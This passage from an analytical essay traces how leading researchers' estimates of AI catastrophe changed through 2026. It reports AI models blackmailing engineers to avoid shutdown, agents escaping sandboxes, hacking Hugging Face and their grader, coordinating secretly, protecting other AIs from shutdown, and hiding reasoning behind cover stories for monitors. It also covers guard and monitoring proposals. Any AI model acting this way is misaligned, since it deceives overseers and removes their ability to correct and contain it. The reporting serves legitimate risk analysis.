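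Hinton's argument about copies then convinced Bengio that human-level AI would become superhuman almost automatically, because it would combine human-like intelligence with a computer's speed and bandwidth. Bengio noticed how cheaply people could adapt a harmless chatbot for malicious purposes, or turn it into an agent that acts on the internet. After reading more safety research, he concluded that nobody knew how to control such an agent.

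### Why it took him so long

Much of the 2023 essay is about why clever people resist this conclusion. Bengio had built his identity on doing something useful for humanity, and to take the risk seriously he had to ask whether his life's work might do terrible harm. He thinks people in that position tend to dismiss the thought or reach for a comforting argument. He told Time that it was like finding out you had been building a bomb. It took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

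In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He talked to colleagues who thought everything would be fine, and afterwards he understood the arguments better but was not reassured.

Bengio was franker in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Asked why he had ignored the danger, he said that he was working on making AI smarter and "you want to feel good about your work". He said money had nothing to do with it. Reason alone had not been enough to overcome that wish, he said, and it took a stronger emotion, his love for his children and grandson. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also raised a 2019 newspaper remark in which Bengio had reportedly called such fears "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had probably meant the *Terminator* films, "time travel and stuff", but admitted that he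 had been hiding behind the belief that the danger was far away.

This unusually honest account explains how a good argument can leave an expert unmoved for years, but it can't show that the argument is good. Sceptics explain the opposite view in a similar way, saying that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction or need to believe that their safety work matters. Wiblin said he found such explanations unpersuasive when people applied them to him, and Bengio agreed that there was no substitute for answering objections one by one. Bengio runs a non-profit that exists because AI is dangerous, so the wish to feel good about his work now inclines him to believe in the danger. He wrote in 2023 that biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

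He also argues that scientists and decision-makers need different kinds of caution. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi was being careful about what he claimed, while Szilard was being careful about what might happen if they were wrong. A lot of the disagreement between AI researchers is about which kind of caution their role requires.

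### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

Bengio first publicly endorsed the worry by signing the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tegmark, published the letter in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research. Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and tens of thousands of other people also signed. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not.

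Most signatories had nothing to pause, because the request applied to only a handful of companies. None of those companies stopped, and Musk launched an AI company of his own that year. People could also sign without believing that AI might cause extinction, since the letter raised propaganda and lost jobs too. In a statement quoted in Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Bengio said he signed because of an "unexpected acceleration" and probably would not have done so a year earlier.

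The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May 2023. Krueger, Bengio's former student, suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one sentence than on a letter. The Statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Hinton signed, along with Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement, said that experts still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks and that it hoped to make this easier.

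Signing the Statement committed a person to a view about priorities, but not to any probability, date or policy. People who put the risk at anything from 1% to 90% could sign it. So could both a biologist afraid of AI-designed viruses and a computer scientist afraid of rogue machines. Company heads signed it and went on building more powerful models. Critics took this as evidence that the Statement was partly marketing, since a firm gains when the public thinks its product is powerful enough to end the world.

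The list is good evidence that by mid-2023 a scientist could talk about extinction without losing respect, but much weaker evidence that large numbers of scientists had changed their minds. Russell had been warning about the risk for almost a decade, and many others on the list may have been worried for just as long but had no statement to sign.

### LawZero's plan

For most of the next two years, Bengio warned of a problem he could not solve. In an interview published in January 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he told Goldman (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with "no notion of how we could fix the problem". He said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his research at LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025.

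LawZero's plan responds to what Bengio sees as a flaw in how companies train AI today. They first train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers that people rate highly. Bengio believes that both stages produce goals nobody chose. By imitating people, the model can pick up their desires, including the desire to stay alive. The rewards then encourage flattery and concealment whenever those get higher ratings than the truth. Companies try to correct these problems, but Bengio compares this to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing.

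Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing anyone. Engineers would train it on much the same text as current models, but label nearly all of that text as something somebody said. They would label a much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The network would learn to find the explanation that best fits all the data, and to give the probability that any statement is true.

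Suppose the data contains thousands of posts claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model learns that some people write such posts, and can produce more of them. Scientist AI would have to explain why people wrote them. Given everything else in the data about the planet, the best explanation is that those people share a false belief. Because the labels separate facts from claims, a user could then ask what shape the Earth is, rather than what somebody might say about it. The system would also estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

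Like a weather model, a predictor of this kind would have no stake in what happens. LawZero wants to use it first as a guard on other companies' AI agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and the guard would block the action if that chance was too high or the estimate too unreliable.

Holden Karnofsky asked in 2012 why powerful AI could not be a tool that plans and leaves the decision to people. Bengio's Scientist AI is a detailed attempt at such a tool, and it faces the same objection that customers want agents. His newer work tries to turn this predictor into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve the user's goal without doing harm. The danger is that training will push the agent towards actions that the guard, which judges harm, wrongly considers safe. To avoid this, he would have one network both choose actions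 and judge their harm, and train it not to exploit the areas where its judgement of harm is uncertain.

Bengio says he can prove that such a system would be astronomically unlikely to achieve a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. The guarantee wouldn't cover people who used the system to do harm or removed the guard. It also depends on training conditions that the first working versions would probably not meet, Bengio told 80,000 Hours. He had not yet published the mathematics, and in April 2026 his confidence rested on theory rather than on a trained system that had passed a hard test.

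In his summary of the interview, Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be that reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview. Canada and Germany have since provided 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), but training a model to rival the best commercial ones would cost billions. Bengio answers that the guard can come first, because it needs much less computing power and would leave time to develop the rest. That seems reasonable if companies use the guard, but they will have little reason to if it blocks too much useful work.

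Hinton and Bengio now disagree about what to aim for. Hinton expects people to lose control of superintelligence and wants it to care about them when that happens. Bengio thinks people can keep control by building systems that have no hidden aims.

### Hopeful about the solution, alarmed about the race

The autumn headlines alone give the impression that Bengio changed his mind again. On 16 September 2026 The Korea Times quoted him as saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI. In November he said that people had become guinea pigs in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, and CBS News quoted him as saying "we're racing towards huge dangers".

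These warnings are compatible with what he said in January. He had become more hopeful that a technical solution exists, which is different from expecting companies to adopt it in time. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that he was confident people could create AI that stays under their control. In the same speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he attacked the companies for saying competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He asked governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to make developers report incidents, carry liability insurance and prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy.

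The order of his worries has changed, though. In April he said that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. A technical solution would do little to prevent a dictatorship, since an honest and obedient AI could serve a dictator well.

It is impossible to say whether Bengio's p(doom) has fallen, or by how much. When Wiblin reminded him of the 20% he gave in 2023, he declined to update it, saying that nobody has the data to calculate such a number. He added that even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be unacceptable to him. On that view, it hardly matters for policy whether the figure is 5% or 50%, which may be why he stopped giving one.

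### Which of their reasons were new?

The new evidence in 2023 was about timing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that AI was advancing faster than Hinton and Bengio had forecast, and both revised their forecasts. Few experts had expected such fast progress, and the years since have supported the revision. But the early arrival of advanced AI is not evidence that it is dangerous, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out when they criticised Etzioni's poll.

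The arguments for danger were old. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not die and could learn by talking to each other, and engineers had been training networks as parallel copies for years before Hinton saw what that implied. By 2019, Bostrom and Russell had both explained why a machine with almost any goal might resist being switched off. Bengio had read Russell's version and continued his work. In 2023, an argument about some future machine became an argument about the next few models. That is a sensible reason to act differently, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than Russell had said. Bengio also took part of his case from Hinton, so the two reversals are not fully independent.

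Evidence about how AI systems behave came later. In tests at Anthropic, its Claude model sometimes tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. Hinton pointed out that the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, which makes the attack itself less surprising. But he said they had also worked together to deceive the researchers and hide what they did. Deception and concealment are the sort of subgoals he had in mind. Neither case shows an AI trying to get rid of people.

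In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio offers several hypotheses about the causes. Self-preservation could come from planning, because a system that stays switched on can achieve more. It could also come from imitating people, who often write about survival. Bengio explains that he uses "seeks" to describe a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and is not claiming that AI systems have human-like intentions.

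He began to suspect that imitation matters more than he had thought after an experiment showed that some models act to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He told Wiblin that he could not easily see how this would help a model reach its own goals, whereas protecting others of your kind is very human. If he is right, part of the problem comes from models imitating the text they were trained on, not from planning, and Hinton's subgoal argument explains less of the recent misbehaviour than it seems to.

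Some critics accept that the two men are sincere but think they focus on the wrong dangers. The journalist Alex Reisner, quoted in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, heard Bengio warn that people might one day use powerful AI to sway public opinion, and complained that he didn't mention the fake videos already doing so. Bengio had worked on bias and discrimination for years before 2023, so the complaint describes what he now chooses to talk about more fairly than what he knows.

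## Why did warnings from inside the AI industry grow louder in 2026?

In September 2026, people who were still building the most capable models publicly gave much the same warnings as Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for the companies they warn about. The head of one frontier company asked the whole industry to slow down. New evidence had made some of these insiders more worried over the summer, while others had held their views for years and people suddenly began to listen.

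### The summer's break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the OpenAI models included an unreleased one that the company called "even more capable".

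The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behavior alarmed safety researchers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack into the "grader", the system scoring their work.

The public learned about this slowly. According to the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, but the company gave only a partial account, at the end of July. In August, an investigation by METR showed that the events had been much worse than that account suggested. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien campaign against building superintelligence, so they have a reason to present the events in the worst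 light. But Moody, who dislikes the dramatic way people talk about these incidents, also writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known about one of them for months before disclosing it.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Some observers also pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. Both points are reasons not to see the break-ins as a rebellion. But the testers wanted the agents to stay inside the test, and the agents got out. That is a small failure of control, and nobody has shown that the same methods would contain a more capable system.

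### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the posts at length but wrongly dates them to the Sunday. Coxon said that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

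Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pressing on.

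Hubinger replied the same day that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his figure of over 10% in the same post. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was more informative than the resignation because Hubinger leads that work.

Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. His 10% is therefore a forecast about systems that did not yet exist. It also covers the ten years to 2036, a longer period than Coxon's warning, which ran to the end of the decade.

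Some news reports misreported who had resigned. ABC News refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers", apparently meaning Coxon and Hubinger, but Coxon had worked on pretraining and Hubinger had not left. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) correctly describes Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment science lead.

Samuel Marks, who also does research at Anthropic, supported the warning. He wrote that the people developing AI think it could wipe out humanity, and that concern generally rises with seniority. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports his remark alongside the reaction of a senior Pentagon official, who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". If Marks is right, senior staff may be more concerned because they see more of the unreleased models and internal plans. Another possible explanation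 is that Anthropic's founders started the company partly out of concern about safety, so its longest-serving staff were probably among the most worried to begin with. Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues, which is much less reliable than a survey.

By 13 September, Coxon's thread had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, puts this at 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Seniority doesn't explain the difference, because Leike had co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months.

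Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings had little effect, but that the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics then made the public receptive enough for a fairly ordinary resignation to cause widespread alarm. If so, the size of the reaction is good evidence that the public mood had changed, but very little evidence of how many insiders had changed their minds.

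### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Within days, Amodei told staff and critics, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He had long been worried, as his 25% estimate from 2025 shows. In January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). But he also described what was coming as "turbulent and inevitable". By September he thought companies could and should control its speed.

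Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that he had concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a swarm of more capable agents with the same bad behaviour could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

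A botnet of that size would be a disaster, but it would leave nearly everyone alive. Amodei says the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails, but he doesn't explain how it would lead to extinction. He therefore agrees with Hubinger about where events are heading, but his essay doesn't support Hubinger's 10% estimate.

Amodei still thinks the pause people called for in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time could not deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world. Studying them for alignment problems, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

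This is a good reason to want a slowdown now but not earlier, even if his estimate of the danger hasn't risen. But it could also be used to delay action forever, because a developer in 2028 could call the models of 2026 bacteria too.

Amodei's plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would have the same sort of access as employees and could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to let them in regardless of what its competitors did. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would then try to reach a deal with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, so he was asking for less than the temporary ban Coxon had raised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

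It is unclear whether Amodei's estimate of the risk has risen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what people do. He could hold that view and still estimate the risk by forecasting what people will do, as he presumably did when he said 25%, but he did not repeat or replace that figure.

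### Staff fears in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Axios about the internal debates and said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, although none yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

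Reinforcement learning is part of the problem, because more capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing what the company wanted, sometimes by getting around a guardrail. Researchers used to catch much of this by reading the reasoning models wrote out before answering, but newer models write out less of it. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

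So the models are getting better at cheating while their overseers see less of how the models reach their answers. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This worry is more specific than a p(doom), and other researchers can test it by giving a model a known chance to cheat and counting how often the monitors notice when it does.

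Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what thousands of employees think, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the fears in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

### Has Christiano become more worried?

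Paul Christiano has published more detailed estimates than almost anyone else in the debate. He now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board on 9 September 2026. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he said that week that recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave a figure in a November interview, speaking as a private citizen (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

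The 2023 figures in the table come from his post *My views on "doom"* and from a podcast that TechRadar reported.

| Date | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, post | 22% | AI takeover | No time limit |
| 2023, post | 11% | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| 2023, podcast | 10–20% | AI takeover in which many or most humans die | None given |
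| 2023, podcast | Up to about 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI |
| November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | Within one year |
| November 2026 | "Significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | Within one year, if developers go full speed ahead |

Christiano told Patel that the risk had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe". His 2026 estimate of 10% is lower than his 2023 estimate of 22%, but it covers only the next twelve months. The 2023 estimate has no time limit and includes takeovers by later generations of AI that today's systems might help to build.

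Christiano's 10% estimate for the coming year shows that he now expects the danger much sooner, but it doesn't show that he expects more of it overall. If his earlier 22% had been spread evenly over twenty years, the yearly risk would have been 1 − 0.78^(1/20), or about 1.2%, and 10% is eight times as high. But he never said that the risk was even. He may always have expected most of it to fall in the few years when superintelligence arrives, and may now think those years have come. His total could then still be 22%, with 10 points in the coming year and 12 points later.

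Another of his November estimates gives a better clue. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If the whole takeover risk came from superintelligence, a 10% risk would imply

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30

or a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. The real figure should be higher, because the one-in-three assumes no slowdown, and on that assumption he put the takeover risk well above 10%. In 2023 he had given 15% to a takeover by the AI systems that humans themselves build. So he may have come to see superintelligence as more dangerous as well as closer, but this is a lot to read into rough numbers from a conversation.

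Because the timescale is short, Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a rival can steal the methods, a company that later slows down for safety loses its lead to that rival. Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

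### Aaronson's 2% and Irving's 50%

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who took a two-year post at OpenAI to work on AI safety, also gave an estimate of AI doom that is easy to misread. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a blog post from March 2023, listed his estimate as 2%, the lowest in a list that went above 90%. That December, Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* explained that the 2% covered only the classic scenario in which something like Bostrom's paperclip-making AI destroys humanity. He gave a "much higher" probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI played some causal part, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything people do, including starting wars and failing to stop pandemics.

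He also revealed how he had arrived at the number. His friends who worry about AI might consider about 50% sane, and all his other friends about 0.1%. He took the geometric mean:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

Aaronson jokingly called this "rigorous Bayesian methodology" and said it would make both camps sneer at him equally. A table that lists his 2% next to Christiano's worked estimates compares two very different things.

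Aaronson's attitude has clearly changed since 2009, when he thought human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he says that governments need to be much more cautious. He cites AI systems that lie to achieve a goal and hack their own tests, and companies that drop their safety commitments when these get in the way.

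He was still "not nearly as confident" of doom as the book. He didn't know whether an AI's goals are as independent of its intelligence as the book claims, and he suspected that practical bottlenecks would hold up an AI that tried to cover the planet with self-replicating machines. The post gives no new probability to compare with his earlier 2%.

Geoffrey Irving's 50% estimate, from October 2026, assumes that someone creates superintelligence. Multiplying it by Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year gives a risk of about 17% from systems built in that year. Showing that Irving had changed his mind would require an earlier estimate from him with the same condition.

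### What do mathematical proofs have to do with danger?

Christiano said he was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and by METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The proof is excellent evidence of what AI can do, and it challenges the expectation that AI would stop short of the best human experts.

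The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence of danger. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, so a company can train a model on huge numbers of problems without anyone judging the answers. An AI could not practice taking over a country this way. It would have to predict what soldiers, officials and rival companies will do, and some of its mistakes would get it caught. People also cannot infer a model's aims from a proof. As far as anyone can tell, the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis was doing exactly what the mathematician wanted.

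The results matter for AI research because ideas there, as in mathematics, can often be checked: researchers can measure whether a change has made a model better. A system that finds ideas mathematicians had missed for a century might also find better training methods, and its successor might find even better ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It worked from internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

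In the intelligence explosion Good described, each generation of AI would shorten the wait for the next, again and again. A single doubling of speed falls short of that. It could be the start of one, or it could level off once AI has taken over the easier parts of the work and researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. The question is fair because customers pay for useful work, not test scores, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company can get.

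Faster progress makes AI more dangerous mainly by leaving less time to make it safe. Suppose safety researchers need three years to learn how to control superintelligence, and companies were on course to build it in four. If progress doubles in speed, superintelligence arrives after two years, a year before the researchers are ready, even though the technology is no harder to control than before. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the researchers need only a year and a half and still finish in time.

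A lot depends on whether AI helps capabilities research or safety research more. AI makes the fastest progress where success is easy to measure, and it is easier to measure whether a model solves harder problems than whether it is honest. I expect capabilities research to gain more, but METR's estimate doesn't settle this.

Of the evidence insiders cite, only the break-ins and the cheating in tests bear directly on how AI systems behave when nobody wants them to do harm. Amodei's argument depends on both the summer's misbehaviour and the rapid growth in ability. He assumes that models will still misbehave once they are more capable. They may not, because developers now know about the problem and can train against it, and a smarter model should understand better what people want from it. But training against cheating can also teach a model to hide it. If Mills' sources are right about the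 cover stories, fewer incidents would not be enough to show that the models had improved.

### Were the warnings marketing?

When Hubinger wrote his post, Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or what Axios called "fear marketing".

The suspicion has some basis, and critics had said much the same about the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. Quartz had already written that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, LaBossiere (2026) adds that frightened governments may pass rules that rich AI companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow down. A slower race hurts the leading company less than the companies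 trying to catch up.

Coxon had expected the accusation and wrote in his thread that "this is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he kept none of them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked both companies. This is a convincing defence of Coxon's motives, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, or Amodei, who co-founded the company and stood to gain a great deal from the sale.

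Hubinger's post would be poor advertising, though, because he said in it that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. A company that wanted to profit from fear would tell people that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and safe in its own. Amodei's essay fits the accusation better. In it, he presents Anthropic as the careful company and asks governments to make its competitors match a commitment that Anthropic has chosen for itself.

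The timing also makes it less likely that the warnings were invented to promote the share sale. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic had already gone public when Axios published its report on staff fears. Employees who said that its best models might be too dangerous to release were not helping the share price, and neither was the company's decision to delay training a new one. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also backed Coxon's warning.

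I don't think marketing explains most of what the insiders said, although it may well have influenced how the companies presented it. Karpf's main objection is that a chief executive, even a sincere one, has an interest in where the speed limit is set and so is the wrong person to set it.

Sincere estimates can still be inaccurate. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) makes much the same complaint as Shendruk, and adds that journalists treat a figure from an alignment science lead as an expert estimate. Hubinger knows more than almost anyone about how Anthropic's models misbehave. He is a good witness to the lack of a plan because he can observe it, but a much less reliable guide to the chance that everyone will be dead by 2036.

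## Who has stayed sceptical or become less worried, and why?

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known critics of AI extinction scenarios, all remained sceptical after the break-ins and staff warnings of 2026, but their views differ. LeCun thinks competent engineers can make AI safe. Marcus expects AI to cause deaths but finds extinction far-fetched. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI, but they admitted in September that they had expected companies to be more careful.

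Prominent worriers who have become less worried are much harder to find. Bengio comes closest. He told Goldman that his research has made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Others came to expect dangerous AI to arrive later, which is easily mistaken for thinking it less dangerous.

### LeCun on why machines would not want power

Yann LeCun has been sceptical for years. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

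Yann LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced that wish to evolution. Our ancestors lived in groups where power and status helped them survive and have children. Machines have no such history, they argued, so a machine would want power only if somebody built it to.

Stuart Russell replied on Facebook with a toy version of the subgoal argument that Hinton also makes. In his example, a robot's only reward is 1 point for fetching coffee. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first, but the robot can press a button that disables that person. Pressing the button raises its expected reward from 0.95 points to 1, so a robot that maximises its reward will press it, even without ambition or a survival instinct.

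LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out the safeguards. If disabling a person carries a penalty of 100 points, pressing the button is worth 1 − 100 = −99, so the robot doesn't press it. If the robot misbehaves unexpectedly, its designers can add another penalty. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee.

He has since proposed a full design based on this idea. The system would use a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action, and choose actions that reach its goal without breaking built-in rules. Engineers could state a rule directly, which would be an advantage over today's language models, which learn how to behave from examples and rewards.

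But a penalty covers only the actions its author thought of. The robot in the example could still lock the door, or tell the person that the off switch is broken. Adding penalties later works only while people can still change the machine, and a machine that expects to lose points from the change has a reason to prevent it. LeCun often compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement. But they learned a lot from crashes, so the comparison holds only if people can still build a better superintelligence after the first serious failure of one.

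LeCun also thinks today's AI lacks essential abilities. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end" with large language models, according to a news summary from NYU (2026), where he teaches. He wants systems that understand and reason about the physical world. If he is right, companies won't reach superintelligence by enlarging their current models, and the short deadlines in this year's warnings are wrong.

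This argument is about timing, however, and LeCun's own new company, AMI Labs, is building the world models he thinks current AI lacks. If it succeeds, the argument will no longer hold, and his case for calm will depend entirely on his claims about motives and built-in rules.

### Were the agents only escaping from bad sandboxes?

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's break-ins, which he called "totally preventable". He said the companies put the agents in test environments (sandboxes) that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

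He is right about the sandboxes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that OpenAI did not protect itself well enough and that known methods would have prevented the attack.

The poorly secured sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, or tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. OpenAI had given them the goal of doing well on a test, and they pursued it in ways nobody wanted. LeCun's description therefore fits the agents' goal but not their methods, which look a lot like those of Russell's coffee robot.

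LeCun's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his case for built-in rules. In 2019 he assumed that only a foolish designer would leave out the safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If the labs can't seal a test environment, they may not write good rules for a superintelligence either. Kapoor and Narayanan add that containing more capable agents is an unsolved problem, so competent companies could fail too.

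LeCun was ruder about the people who disagree with him, calling Amodei "deluded" and saying that effective altruists inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia". Neither remark addresses their arguments. He also has a stake in the dispute, since AMI Labs is a bet that the other companies have chosen the wrong technology. But he doesn't think the warnings are a sales pitch, and called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

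### Marcus asks how AI would kill everyone

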